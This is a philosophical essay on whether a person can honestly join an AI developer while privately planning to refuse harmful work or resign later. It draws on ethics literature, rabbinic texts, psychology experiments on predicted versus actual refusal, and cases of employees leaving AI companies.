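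The recruit did not lie on the form, but did swear an oath to obey orders. Soldiers must refuse a plainly criminal order, such as an order to shoot prisoners. But an order to deploy to a war they consider unjust is usually lawful, and the army assumes they will go. The philosopher Jeff McMahan argues in *Killing in War* (2009) that soldiers who fight for an unjust cause act wrongly even if they follow the rules of combat. If he is right, the oath cannot oblige the recruit to fight in such a war, but the recruit still misled the army by taking it with a private exception. Similarly, Marta may be right that no contract could oblige her to help cause a catastrophe, and still have deceived the company that hired her.

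Ehren Watada, a US Army lieutenant who had joined in 2003, refused to deploy to Iraq in 2006 because he had come to believe that the war was illegal. He offered to serve in Afghanistan, but the army declined and put him on trial. The trial ended without a verdict, and he left the army in 2009. He hadn't planned to refuse when he enlisted, so people can disagree about his refusal without doubting that he joined honestly.

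### What an AI developer can expect

Neither comparison fits a frontier AI developer very well. Many medical treatments are available only from licensed professionals, so a patient whose doctor refuses may be unable to get treatment elsewhere. Marta has not agreed to care for any patient, so Savulescu's main argument barely applies to her refusal to build a test. People who expect AI to cure diseases might reply that patients suffer whenever the work slows down. That would be a reason to want the work done, but it would not give Marta a doctor's duty to do it.

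The developer is not a state defending its citizens either, even if it sells to the army. Marta can resign at any time, whereas a soldier usually can't, so refusing may be the soldier's only way to stay out of an unjust war. She therefore has less need to keep a secret exception to her agreement. The company can also dismiss her just as quickly as she can resign.

Marta's relationship with the company is therefore mainly a commercial agreement that either side can end, and she has fewer obligations than a doctor or soldier would. She doesn't have to share the company's aims or promise to stay, but she does have to answer questions truthfully and either do the work she agreed to do or say openly that she won't. If the work she would refuse is a large part of the job, she should say so before accepting. Leaving out a small limit that nobody asks about is more forgivable, though it would still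 be better to mention it.

Some jobs at a developer also carry a duty to outsiders. If Marta decided whether a model was safe to release, the public would depend on her somewhat as patients depend on a doctor. If she secretly planned to stop doing part of that work, she could endanger people who had not agreed to the risk, so her employer would need to know about the plan in time to find someone else to do it.

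### Working badly in secret

The LessWrong post about OpenAI appeared after the company accepted a Pentagon contract on terms that Anthropic had refused. Others were saying that OpenAI's employees had a duty to resign. The post argued that they only had a duty to stop doing good work, and that they could easily find other jobs if OpenAI eventually fired them for it.

The participant who had written about the unwritten clause called this dishonourable and argued that it needs far more justification than quitting. An employee who has lost faith in a company can leave and oppose it in public, as this critic had done by protesting outside OpenAI. Another commenter distinguished benevolence from trustworthiness. Strangers can't easily check whether someone cares about humanity, but they can check whether that person keeps agreements, including agreements with people he or she dislikes. An employee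 who secretly works against a bad employer gives everyone else a reason to wonder whether that employee would work against them too.

The author replied that OpenAI's leaders had broken the agreement first, by recruiting people to a philanthropic project to benefit humanity and then turning to profit and military work. The critic accepted this point, but wanted anyone who proposes such conduct to explain what the company has done wrong, because people can make the same proposal against any unpopular target. The critic also thought the author had been unfair to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who had publicly urged the government not to punish Anthropic.

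The author compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose again and again whether to cooperate with or betray each other. A player who always cooperates with someone who betrays them will keep losing. Another participant pointed out that when players sometimes betray each other by accident, each can come to feel that the other is the one who keeps doing it. Employees and managers could both believe they were only retaliating.

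The author's reply is somewhat persuasive for people who joined OpenAI in its early years because of its mission. If the company abandoned that mission, they may owe it less loyalty, and could reasonably leave without notice or criticise it in public. It is much less clear that they owe it less honesty, and deceiving the company would also mean deceiving colleagues who had broken no promises. The reply doesn't help Marta, because she would be joining after the change and would know about it.

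One commenter had once considered joining OpenAI in order to do a bad job, but found it a close call ethically and decided against it. They thought it would be far worse to join in good faith and secretly turn against the company later, because friends and future employers would then learn that years of reliable behaviour guaranteed nothing. That may be right about what other people would learn, but the company seems to have a stronger complaint against someone who joined intending to do a bad job, because it would never have had any honest work from them.

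Secret objectors face more legal risk than some of them expect. paulb, who recommended quiet quitting, suggested that only damaging or stealing company property would be illegal, and that being bad at one's job certainly isn't. That is generally true for people who are trying to do the job, but someone who took it intending only to pretend could face a claim of promissory fraud. The Fourth Circuit also found two reporters disloyal even though they had done their supermarket work well enough.

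An employee can do what the contract requires and no more without deceiving anyone. One of the post's critics thought working this way was probably justified when the employer is evil. Marta could do that and tell her manager why.

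## Can someone sincerely plan a change of heart?

Marta could tell the company everything about her plan and still be fooling herself. This danger is greatest when an applicant plans to work at a developer until the experience turns them against it, and then to resign in public. The plan is appealing because a change of mind gave Sofia Liguori's farewell letter much of its force, but Liguori had not planned to change her mind.

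### The dilemma

Marta already believes that building tests to tune a training run is wrong, so she can't plan a sincere change of heart on that point. If she announced in two years that she had come to see the harm, the announcement would be staged, and anyone who found her old forum posts could prove that she saw it before she applied.

Owen, another invented applicant, thinks the developer probably does more good than harm. Several people he respects joined with the same opinion and lost it, and he expects to lose it too. He can predict this change, much as he can predict that he will need reading glasses at fifty. But he can't intend it the way he can intend to resign, because his beliefs depend on what he finds out.

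His prediction also undermines his current view. Suppose he thinks there is a 30 percent chance that the company does net harm, and expects a year inside to move that estimate either up to 80 percent or down to 10. If he expects to learn from evidence, his estimate today should equal the average of the two later ones, weighted by how likely each is. He should therefore give himself only about a 29 percent chance of ending up at 80. If he thought that chance was 90 percent, the average would be 73 percent, and that should already be his estimate. So if he approves of the company now but confidently expects to turn against it, he must think something other than evidence will change his mind, such as spending every day with frightened colleagues.

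Some applicants fall between the two. They believe the work is wrong, but the belief doesn't yet move them enough to turn down the job. They hope for more courage later, and that courage would be real if it came. But they have given no reason why acting on the belief should get easier once they have a large salary to lose.

### Plans that avoid the dilemma

An applicant can sincerely plan to leave on 1 January 2029 without needing a change of heart, because leaving is an act she can intend now. But if she thinks the work is wrong, she has to explain why she won't leave sooner. Unless she has a reason to wait, such as needing time to earn standing, she is only postponing the decision by setting a date.

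A person can also sincerely plan to leave if a specific condition is met. Marta already thinks the release of a model that failed the company's own safety tests would be a good reason to leave, so she would only need to learn that it had happened. Owen might not know whether managers delay a release when the safety team asks. He can decide to leave if he discovers that they don't, because this new evidence would change his beliefs but not his standards.

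In *Agency and Evidence*, the philosophers Berislav Marušić and John Schwenkler give the example of a runner who decides to enter a marathon. She can decide to run unless she injures her ankle, because an injury is a reason not to run. But if she decides to run unless she would rather stay in bed that morning, she has only decided to start training and see how she feels. Similarly, someone who says "I'll leave if they release a model that failed its tests" has made a decision about leaving. Someone who says "I'll leave if I come to feel that I must" has left the question open, which is nothing to be ashamed of but isn't a plan to leave.

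### "I will sin and repent"

The oldest close parallel is in the Mishnah, a collection of rabbinic law from around 200 CE. If a person says, "I shall sin and repent, sin and repent," then "they do not afford him the opportunity to repent" (translation from Posen Library's *Atonement of Sins*). Yom Kippur, the annual Day of Atonement, also brings no atonement to someone who sins counting on it.

A common explanation is that the repentance would not be genuine. The commentary in Sefaria's *Yom Kippur* describes someone who sins while planning to repent as trying to "trick" the system. Repentance requires regretting the sin, but this person had already accepted that regret when deciding to sin.

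The Tanya, an eighteenth-century Hasidic work, offers a subtler reason in a chapter reproduced in Israel National News' *Tanya/Iggeres Ha’Teshuvah*. The sinner could have resisted the temptation but relied on repenting later, so the prospect of repentance caused the sin. The same reasoning applies to Marta's decision about the job. If she would have turned the company down without her plan to leave, then the plan causes her to work on the harmful tests.

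In the Talmud, the later rabbinic discussion of the Mishnah, Rav Huna explains why the sinner's words occur twice. He cites his teacher Rav, who said that once a person has repeated a sin, it comes to seem permitted to them (translated in Hadran's *Yoma 87*). Marta might lie awake after building her first harmful test, but by the fortieth she would think of it as ordinary work.

The rabbis thought such people could still repent. In *Mishneh Torah, Repentance.4* (Sefaria), the twelfth-century legal scholar Maimonides lists "I will sin and then repent" among 24 things that hold repentance back, but adds that none of them prevents it entirely. The Tanya likewise accepts repentance from someone who achieves it through struggle. An applicant with a staged plan could therefore still have a real change of heart, but couldn't count on it.

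The Mishnah adds that Yom Kippur does not atone for wrongs against other people until the wrongdoer has made peace with them. A public resignation may warn people, but it doesn't by itself make amends to anyone endangered by two years of work on stronger models.

### The toxin puzzle

While the rabbis doubted the later repentance, Gregory Kavka's *The Toxin Puzzle* (1983) raised a doubt about the earlier intention. Kavka imagined a billionaire who offers you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a vial of toxin the following afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting damage. A perfect brain scanner will check whether you have the intention. If you do, the money will be in your account hours before you are due to drink, and you can keep it even if you don't drink.

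If you plan tonight to change your mind tomorrow, you don't intend to drink the toxin. At most, Kavka writes, you intend to intend to drink it. By tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking can't affect that. You know tonight that you will then have no reason to drink and a good reason not to. Kavka concludes that intentions depend on reasons for the act itself, and that a reward for merely having the intention can't produce one.

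A plan to leave can also bring its benefits before it is carried out. On the day Marta accepts the job, her intention to leave eases her conscience and stops her friends from arguing with her. If that were all she wanted from it, she would have the full benefit by the end of the first week, and leaving two years later would only cost her a salary. Because she could foresee this when she signed, she would be in the position of Kavka's character, who grits his teeth as midnight approaches and mutters that he will drink the toxin.

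Kavka's character, however, has no reason to drink, whereas Marta will have an excellent reason to leave if the work is harmful. The puzzle threatens the plans of people who expect that, when the day comes, the harm will no longer seem a reason to go, but not a plan to resign over a failed safety test. It also counts against Owen, who would need to intend a belief, because Kavka thinks people can't believe whatever they want, just as they can't intend whatever they want.

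*So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* names David Gauthier and Edward McClennen as the most prominent dissenters from Kavka's conclusion. They think it can be rational to carry out a plan because adopting the whole plan was worthwhile. On this view, Marta could have a reason to leave even after her fears had faded, because only a plan that ended with leaving justified her joining. But their view helps only people who really do leave. Someone who would pour the toxin away in the afternoon didn't intend at midnight to drink it, whatever theory of rationality they held.

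The billionaire also forbids side bets, such as a contract to give all your money to your least favourite political party if you don't drink, but Marta is free to make a side bet of her own.

### Parfit's Russian

A side bet is most useful to someone who expects to lose their present reasons. *Later selves and moral principles* (Parfit, 1973) describes a young nineteenth-century Russian who will inherit vast estates in several years. As a socialist, he intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he begs her. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should think that he no longer exists and that the man asking for her consent is only his later self.

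In middle age he does ask. Most of us think that the person who received a promise can release the one who made it. Parfit suggests that the wife may reasonably feel she made hers to a young man who is no longer there, so her older husband cannot release her. Parfit defends this with a theory that being the same person over time consists in connections of memory, character and intention, which can be stronger or weaker. The case differs from that of a smoker who asks a friend to withhold cigarettes, because addiction clouds the smoker's judgement, while the older Russian thinks clearly and disagrees with his younger self.

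Marta resembles the young Russian if she fears that money and friendly colleagues will wear away her objections. But his land goes to the peasants automatically unless his wife signs, whereas Marta has to act to carry out her plan. A friend could remind her of a promise or publish a letter she wrote before joining, but only Marta can resign, and by then she disagrees with the letter.

Parfit's reasoning may also undermine the Russian's plan. Simon Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, points out that if the older man is a different self, the young man is giving away somebody else's inheritance. Parfit thinks that a person can plausibly bind only their present self. Beck adds that twenty years will have changed the wife too, so she may no longer be bound by a promise her earlier self made. Similarly, if Marta insists that a Marta who wants to stay would be someone else, she has less right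 to decide that person's career.

The later self may also be wiser. After two years at the company, Marta will know things that she can't know as an applicant. If she decides to stay, she might feel that she has matured, whether she stays because she has watched managers hold back an unsafe model or because she has bought a house that she can't afford on any other salary. But only the first reason comes from something she has learned, while the second just makes it harder for her to leave.

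Owen's position is the reverse of the Russian's. He is like a young landowner who has no socialist ideals but expects to acquire some at fifty, and who tells his wife he will give his land away then. The landowner can't ask her to hold him to convictions he doesn't have. If he thinks his older self will be right, he already has a reason to give the land away.

### Professor Procrastinate

Even someone with a sincere intention and stable ideals may not act when the time comes. Philosophers discuss whether people should take this into account using the case of Professor Procrastinate, which Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter made well known in *Oughts, options, and actualism* (1986). In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), a graduate student asks the professor to comment on a paper. If the professor agrees and writes the comments,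 the student will get a first-rate job offer. If she declines, the student will ask someone else, get mediocre comments and receive a second-rate offer. If she agrees but never writes them, the student will get no offer. She is able to write the comments, but if she agreed, she would freely put them off until it was too late.

Actualists judge a choice by what the person would actually do afterwards, so they think the professor should decline. Possibilists think she should agree, because agreeing is part of the best course of action she could take.

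Marta's options have the same invented values as in the earlier calculation: 10 units for joining and refusing harmful work, 4 for an outside job, and −20 for joining without ever refusing. In this example, she would never refuse if she joined, although nothing would stop her from refusing. An actualist would tell her to take the outside job. A possibilist would tell her to join and refuse, and would blame her for not refusing.

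Jackson and Pargetter are actualists who think the professor ought to say no, but they also accept that he ought to say yes and then write. It seems impossible for anyone to do both. *Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) quotes their solution, which is that he ought to say no only because he wouldn't write if he said yes. If he did say yes and write, it would no longer be true that he ought to say no, and he would have done everything he ought. Similarly, it can be true both that Marta ought to join and then refuse harmful work, and that she ought not to join. She can't use the first to justify taking the job unless she will actually refuse the work.

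Possibilists object that actualism lets people escape duties by pointing to their own faults. The objection is fair in the professor's case, because her laziness gets her out of some work. But joining an AI developer brings money and prestige, so possibilism is the more convenient theory for an applicant who wants the job: she can truthfully say that she could refuse harmful work. Actualism is the better guide to her decision, because other people will bear the consequences of what she actually does.

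Both answers assume there is a fact about what Marta would do. She may not know that fact, and it may not exist yet if her later choice is still open. *Probabilism* proposes a middle position for open choices, in which her obligations depend on how likely she is to do each thing. In practice, she would weigh the outcomes by her chance of following through, as in the earlier formula.

### Resolving to do what one may fail to do

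There is something strange about calculating the odds of keeping your own resolution. *Belief and Difficult Action* (Marušić 2012) begins with someone who decides to quit smoking after reading that most ex-smokers try several times, often as many as eight to ten, before they succeed. Believing that she will never smoke again would go against the evidence, but if she doesn't believe it, she has to tell her family, "I've decided to quit, but I'll probably fail." Then the decision no longer sounds serious, and she would hardly bother to plan around it, for example by moving her restaurant booking to the non-smoking section.

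Marušić answers that the smoker may believe she will quit, provided it is rational for her to decide to. Whether she smokes is up to her, and she should settle such questions by her reasons for acting rather than by statistics about other people. Marušić and Schwenkler apply this to their runner, who has an 80 percent chance of winning a starting place by lottery and, if she gets one, an 80 percent chance of running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but she can only wait for the lottery, whereas she has to decide whether to run. She should consider the difficulty of running when deciding whether the race is worth the effort and how to prepare, for example by paying for a training group. Marušić and Schwenkler concede that she cannot know that she will run, because she has a 20 percent chance of failing.

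Marušić's argument gives Marta an answer to critics who say that her resolution must be insincere if few people in her position have followed through. It also shows that her preparations are evidence of her sincerity. If she seriously means to refuse, she will live on much less than her salary so that she can afford to lose it. Signing a mortgage that needs every pay cheque would count against her sincerity, just as booking a table in the smoking section would for a smoker who has resolved to quit. The argument doesn't help Owen, because it covers only what is up to the person deciding, and he can't simply decide to be horrified by his employer.

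Brinkerhoff (2021), in *The Promising Puzzle*, is less permissive and considers it morally problematic to promise something when the evidence suggests you won't do it. But Brinkerhoff thinks a person's evidence often supports expecting to succeed, even when many others have tried and failed. Marta could ask whether she has ever given up something valuable on principle. If she once left a well-paid job for reasons of conscience, the general statistics are weaker evidence about what she will do.

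Marušić's view seems right for smokers and runners, whose failures mostly affect themselves. If Marta fails, she harms people who never agreed to take the risk. She may believe she will keep her resolution, but when she decides whether to expose them to that risk, she should give a good deal of weight to a sensible friend's estimate of the odds that she will.

### How people deceive themselves

The friend's odds matter because Marta may be deceiving herself. In ordinary deception, one person knows the truth and gets another to believe something false. It is hard to see how one person could be both the deceiver and the deceived, since a trick rarely works on someone who knows about it.

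The philosopher Alfred Mele avoids this difficulty by denying that self-deception requires a lie or any intention to mislead oneself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), he holds that a person deceives herself when a wish leads her to treat the evidence in a biased way, and the bias leads her to a false belief even though her evidence favours the opposite conclusion. Mele later added that she is aware of a significant chance that she is wrong, and that she mistakes her biased thinking for a proper inquiry.

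Suppose Marta wants to believe that she would resign if the company broke its safety rules. She reads Jacob Coxon's posts several times with admiration. She phones a friend who enjoys working at the company, but never gets round to phoning the two people she knows who joined with a plan like hers and are still there. When she has a doubt, she answers it within a minute and stops thinking about it. By the end of the month she is certain, although she has never told herself anything she knew to be false.

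Mele and others think that people guard most carefully against the mistakes that would hurt them most. If Marta wrongly concludes that she would never leave, she turns down an exciting job this week. If she wrongly concludes that she would leave, the harm comes years later and falls mainly on strangers. She is therefore likely to accept weak evidence that she would leave, since believing it lets her take the job.

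Other philosophers think that people sometimes deceive themselves on purpose but are unaware of the purpose, for example because they have forgotten it over time. In one example, an official destroys the records of her illegal activity and forges diary entries and emails, knowing that she will probably forget having done so. When investigators arrive a year later, she reads the forgeries and honestly believes she is innocent. Marta could do something similar by keeping a diary of slowly growing doubts from her first week, although she had them all before she applied. If she later forgot this, she might resign sincerely remembering a change of heart that never happened.

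On other intentional accounts, one part of the mind hides the purpose from another. Donald Davidson compared the result to "a brain suffering from a perhaps self-inflicted lobotomy", according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*.

An intentional account can also explain how a planned conversion might succeed. An atheist who decides that belief in God is the best bet might live as a believer until she becomes one, and she need not forget that she planned it. Owen could try this by spending his time with the most worried people at the company. But the method relies on people's tendency to believe what they practise, and Owen would spend most of his week building stronger models, so he is at least as likely to talk himself into the company's view.

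Mele's account probably fits more applicants, because few people forge diaries to deceive themselves, but almost everyone reads selectively. His account also requires the self-deceived person's belief to be false, so if Marta is biased but does resign when the time comes, she did not deceive herself, although she was right only by luck.

### A plan to leave as an excuse

People are especially tempted to believe they will leave when the job is attractive for other reasons. Suppose a developer offers Marta $500,000 a year and a nonprofit offers her $130,000. She would like the larger salary and would enjoy telling people she works at the developer, but she does not want to think of herself as someone who helps to endanger the world for money. If she plans to leave in two years, she can take the job without seeing herself that way.

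A plan to leave can serve its purpose even if it is never carried out. At the end of the second year, Marta can decide to stay because the next model is the one that really matters, and she can decide the same about the model after that. Each postponement will sound reasonable, and she will still think of herself as someone who is about to leave.

Wanting the money doesn't prove that Marta's plan is insincere, since people can want a salary and also mean to give it up. She can ask herself whether she would still take the job, for the sake of the plan, if it paid what the nonprofit pays. If not, the plan is probably not her main reason for joining. She can also ask whether she would still intend to leave if nobody would ever hear about her resignation. If not, she may want to be admired for leaving more than she wants to leave. But she is a poor judge of her own answers, for the reasons Mele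 gives, and a friend who doesn't stand to gain from the job may answer more accurately.

### Trying the job in order to learn

This suspicion can be unfair to people who are sincerely unsure. The arguments for and against working at a frontier developer are difficult, and well-informed people disagree about them. Joe Carlsmith, for example, had doubts about Anthropic when he joined it. Applicants can't learn some of the relevant facts from outside, such as how managers behave when a safety result threatens a launch date. People in other professions take jobs to find out whether the work suits them without being accused of self-deception.

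The marathon runner who says she will start training and see how she feels is also being honest, as long as she doesn't tell her sponsors that she has decided to run. Similarly, Owen can say, "I don't know whether this company does harm, and I'm going to spend six months finding out." He doesn't need to predict or stage a change of heart. But he has to be equally ready to conclude that the company does good or that it does harm, and he has to look for evidence against staying.

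The trial is worth more when he is likely to notice bad news and act on it. Keep Owen's estimate of a 30 percent chance that the company does net harm, and add some invented values. If it does good, his career there is worth 10 units. If it does harm, a whole career there is worth −20, but leaving after six months and taking an outside job is worth 2. Taking the outside job straight away is worth 4. If p is the chance that he recognises a harmful company and leaves it, the expected value of the trial is

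0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (2p − 20(1 − p)) = 1 + 6.6p.

This is better than the outside job if p is above about 45 percent. If Owen had initially thought there was a 60 percent chance that the company does harm, he would need a p of about 91 percent. A trial therefore makes sense for someone who leans towards trusting the developer, but the more an applicant suspects it, the more certain they have to be that they would leave.

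The formula depends on the job not distorting Owen's judgement. It might, because his colleagues will be likeable and clever, with answers to his objections. He could protect himself a little by writing down, before he joins, what he would expect to see at a harmful company, and by talking every month to someone who thinks he should never have joined.

Marta would learn less from a trial, because she has already made up her mind about the tests she objects to. She may not know whether a manager would let her refuse them, but she can ask at the interview.

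## How often do people carry out a plan to refuse or leave?

Marta's plan and Owen's trial both depend on how likely they are to act when the time comes. Nobody seems to have measured this likelihood among employees of AI developers. But psychologists have compared what people predict they would do under pressure with what others did, and other researchers have followed employees who said they would leave their jobs.

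### An unethical request in Amsterdam

In 2012 the psychologists Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange published an experiment that resembles Marta's second week at work. Each of 149 students at VU University in Amsterdam met a stern, formally dressed experimenter, who asked for the names of a few fellow students. He then described a study in Rome in which six people had been isolated, unable to see or hear. All six had panicked and some had hallucinated. Two had asked to stop, but the researchers had carried on.

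The experimenter said he wanted to repeat the study on students. He asked the participant to write a message persuading the people they had just named to take part. The message had to include at least two words from a short list, such as "exciting" and "superb", and could not mention the bad effects. He left the participant alone for three minutes to think, and then for seven more in a room with a computer and forms for reporting the research to a university ethics committee.

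Of the 149 students, 114 (77 percent) wrote the message and reported nothing. Another 21 refused to write it, and 14 reported the experimenter. Nine of those 14 had written the message first, so 83 percent of the students wrote it in total.

The psychologists described the same situation to 138 other students and asked what they would do. Fewer than 4 percent predicted that they would comply, and almost two-thirds said they would report the experimenter. But 19 percent thought the average student would comply. If Marta asks a friend how likely she is to refuse, the friend's estimate may be more realistic than her own but still much too high.

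The students also took a personality test, and the scores of those who complied, refused or reported did not differ significantly. Only 35 students refused or reported, so the comparison could have missed a real difference. Still, Marta shouldn't assume that being honest and conscientious in ordinary life means she would refuse.

### Improper questions at a job interview

In *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001) studied people who had something to lose by objecting. They asked 197 women to imagine a male interviewer asking whether they had a boyfriend, whether people found them desirable, and whether women should wear bras to work. Sixty-eight percent said they would refuse to answer at least one question, and 16 percent said they would leave.

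The researchers then advertised for a research assistant and had male interviewers put the same questions to 25 women who applied. All 25 answered every question, and nobody left or reported the interviewer. About a third politely asked why he wanted to know, but most of them waited until the end of the interview.

A sample of 25 is small. Even if 11 percent of all such applicants would refuse, about one in 20 samples of this size would include no one who refused. But the result is very hard to reconcile with the 68 percent who predicted they would refuse.

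The women also mispredicted how they would feel. Among those who imagined the interview, 27 percent expected to be angry and 2 percent afraid. Among those who went through it, 16 percent reported anger and 40 percent some fear. The more afraid a woman was, the less likely she was to challenge the interviewer, while anger made no detectable difference. Marta may be angry when she makes her plan and afraid when her manager asks for the test.

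Anger may help more over a longer period. Alex Turner writes in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that he was sometimes scared during his campaign against the Pentagon contract. He regularly saw a picture on his phone of Alex Pretti, whose killing had prompted the campaign, and he credits his anger with making him go beyond the usual limits of his job.

### From intention to action

Neither experiment tested a plan. The requests surprised participants, who had only minutes to respond. Marta will have thought about refusing for months, which should help her. But the Amsterdam students had only seven euros or course credit at stake, and most would never have to work with the experimenter. Marta would be risking a large salary and the goodwill of people she sees every day. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

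Research on intentions comes closer to the situation of someone who joins a developer planning to refuse or leave later. In *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (2006), Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran pooled 47 experiments. In each, researchers had strengthened the intentions of one randomly chosen group and then compared its behaviour with that of a control group. On average, the two groups differed by 0.66 standard deviations in intention but only 0.36 in behaviour. If the scores follow a bell curve, a typical person in the first group ranked above about 75 percent of the control group in intention, but above only about 64 percent in behaviour.

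In *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, Conner and Norman (2025) reach a similar conclusion from later work. They also report an average correlation of 0.42 between intentions and later behaviour across 465 studies, so intentions account for about 18 percent of the variation in what people do. The link is weaker when researchers control for past behaviour.

Conner and Norman also found that people's feelings about an action are a better predictor of whether they change their behaviour than their opinion of its value. Marta's certainty that refusing is right may therefore matter less than how much she dreads the conversation with her manager.

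Much of this research concerns habits such as exercise and healthy eating. Someone who skips a run on Monday can go on Tuesday, and missing one run does little harm. Marta might have only one important chance to refuse, and she can't infer from averages in exercise studies how likely she is to take it.

### Employees who say they will leave

The most relevant evidence on planned exits comes from employees who told researchers they meant to leave. In *The Turnover Intention–Behaviour Link*, Wong and Cheng (2020) combined results from 216,093 employees in 18 countries. They note that earlier studies differ widely on how often such employees leave. One explanation is that saying on a survey that you intend to leave has no consequences, so people may not think hard about what they would lose until they have to decide.

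*Estimating institutional physician turnover attributable to self-reported burnout and associated financial burden* tracked doctors at Stanford from 2013 to 2015. Of the 133 who said in 2013 that they intended to leave within two years, 33 (25 percent) had left by 2015, compared with 26 (8 percent) of the 333 who had not said this. Doctors who intended to leave were therefore about three times as likely to do so as the others, but most of them stayed.

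Other figures look more encouraging because more doctors left than had said they would. According to the review *Physicians’ intention to leave direct patient care*, 12 percent of a group of English family doctors said they would stop treating patients within five years, and 17 percent did. In a group of Californian specialists, 9 percent expected to stop within three years, and 11 percent did. These totals don't show whether the doctors who left were the ones who had planned to, and at Stanford, 44 percent of those who left had not said they would. Many of the English and Californian doctors were also probably retiring, which takes less courage than resigning in protest.

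The Stanford figure may make people look less reliable than they are. A doctor who planned to leave because of long hours, and then got shorter ones, had a good reason to stay. Similarly, Marta would not be breaking her plan if she stayed because the company never released a model that had failed its safety tests. To estimate properly how likely she is to follow through, we would need to know what people do after the event they named happens, and none of these studies recorded that.

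### Staying in order to be effective

James Thomson, a specialist on East Asia, worked at the State Department and the White House during the escalation of the Vietnam War and left in 1966. Two years later he wrote in *The Atlantic* about why officials who doubted the war had said so little. He blamed the "effectiveness trap". Officials valued a reputation for being effective above all, and arguing too hard against a policy could destroy it. They kept quiet about one decision so that people would listen to them about the next. Even senior men with secure reputations did this, because they didn't want to lose their access to power.

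George Ball, the under secretary of state, argued against escalation so regularly that his colleagues came to treat dissent as his role. Thomson thought that Ball felt better for having spoken and the others felt better for having listened, but the war continued. A developer could treat Marta the same way, by inviting her to object at every meeting about a new model and then training the model anyway.

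Delayed refusal depends on the kind of standing Thomson described. After spending a year earning it, Marta would have something to lose. A manager might tell her, perhaps correctly, that if she refused this test she would lose any say over the release of the next model.

The economist Albert Hirschman drew on Thomson's account in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about how people respond when an organisation gets worse. A customer can escape a bad product by no longer buying it, but an official who resigns over a war still lives in the country fighting it. Hirschman argued that when an organisation would still affect its members after they left, they may find it harder to leave as it deteriorates, because they become increasingly convinced that they must stay to prevent the worst.

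Suppose Marta believes that her presence reduces the company's harm by 5 percent. If the company would otherwise do 10 units of harm in her first year and 100 in her third, she thinks she prevents half a unit in the first year and five in the third. She now has ten times as much reason to stay, although her influence hasn't grown and the company has become far more dangerous. If her influence is really close to zero, she prevents almost nothing in either year, but the growing danger makes this harder for her to admit.

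Some people who stay to prevent harm do prevent it. But this argument for staying is most persuasive when someone's conditions for leaving are likely to be met, so anyone planning to leave should expect to encounter it, probably in their own thinking.

Edward Weisband and Thomas Franck found in *Resignation in Protest* (1975) that of 389 senior American officials who resigned between 1900 and 1970, only 34, or 9 percent, protested publicly. Many of the others presumably had nothing to protest about, so this figure doesn't measure how often objectors spoke out. British ministers protested far more often. Thomson had suggested that this was partly because a minister who resigns keeps a seat in Parliament, while an American official has no similar place to go. Researchers who leave AI developers are better off in this respect than Thomson's colleagues were, since many safety nonprofits would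 be glad to hire them.

### Does working at a developer distort people's judgement?

The officials Thomson described mostly kept their doubts, but an employee of an AI developer might lose theirs. Joe Rogero thinks the pressure to build stronger models can distort everything employees think, do and say. He cites Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher who noticed the effect first-hand.

Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, goes further in *Selling out to AI companies is bad. Period. You will be corrupted* (2025). Elmore thinks one worried person cannot influence a company of a thousand people that is racing its rivals, and that only the company will influence the person. Elmore had supported putting safety-minded people into OpenAI in 2016, when it was small, but thinks the chance to shape such companies had passed by the time ChatGPT succeeded. Elmore thinks the companies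 also influence outsiders, who stop criticising them because they have friends there or hope to be hired.

Owen Cotton-Barratt replied that, judging by the people he knew, corruption didn't seem inevitable, and asked what had convinced Elmore that it was. He added that working at a developer can give people expertise and a better platform for warning the public. Another participant, Jason, was undecided about the advice but suggested that people underestimate how much money, power and prestige will affect their judgement. Jason also suspected that almost everyone thinks they influence others more than others influence them, which cannot be true of everyone.

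Elmore gives no count of how many employees changed their minds, and some evidence points the other way. If Samuel Marks is right that senior staff at Anthropic are more worried than junior staff, years at the company have not persuaded the senior staff that AI is safe. But people can keep a belief and stop drawing the same conclusion from it. After three years, Marta might still think that the race could end in catastrophe, but no longer see this as a reason to refuse a test. Her colleagues may have given her good arguments for that, or she may have become used to the work.

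### Shares

Employees of AI developers often receive much of their pay in shares that vest, or become theirs, in instalments over several years. Those who leave early usually lose any unvested shares.

Suppose a developer gives Marta shares worth $1.2 million that vest evenly over four years. If the share price has tripled after one year, leaving would cost her the remaining three quarters, now worth $2.7 million, which is more than twice the original value of the whole grant. She believes the price rose because the company built stronger models, so the money she would give up by leaving grows along with her reasons to leave.

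Vested shares can be a worry too. Roytburg (2026), in *'I'm just stuck'*, interviewed Andrew Ho, who had left OpenAI in July 2026 after eight months to start a company selling training data. Ho owned about $700,000 of OpenAI shares, a large part of his wealth, but could not sell them until after the company's stock-market listing and a further waiting period. He thought the price might fall by half, and he advised eligible former colleagues to sell in a tender offer, which lets staff sell shares before a listing.

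Selling some shares should make an employee freer to leave, because that money no longer depends on the company. But the next sale or vesting date is also a reason to stay a few more months. Someone who leaves with shares they can't sell still profits when the company does well, which may make them less willing to criticise it. Ho criticised the company's valuation anyway, though he had left for business reasons and had no ethical objection to raise.

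### Daniel Kokotajlo

The best-known counterexample is Daniel Kokotajlo, who joined OpenAI in 2022 to work on governance. He says that in 2023 he told Sam Altman the company should put more effort into safety, and that Altman seemed to agree but little changed. He resigned in April 2024, telling colleagues he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level intelligence.

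OpenAI asked him to sign an exit agreement that would have barred him from ever criticising the company. If he refused, he risked losing vested shares worth about $1.7 million, which he said made up at least 85 percent of his family's wealth. He talked it over with his wife and refused to sign.

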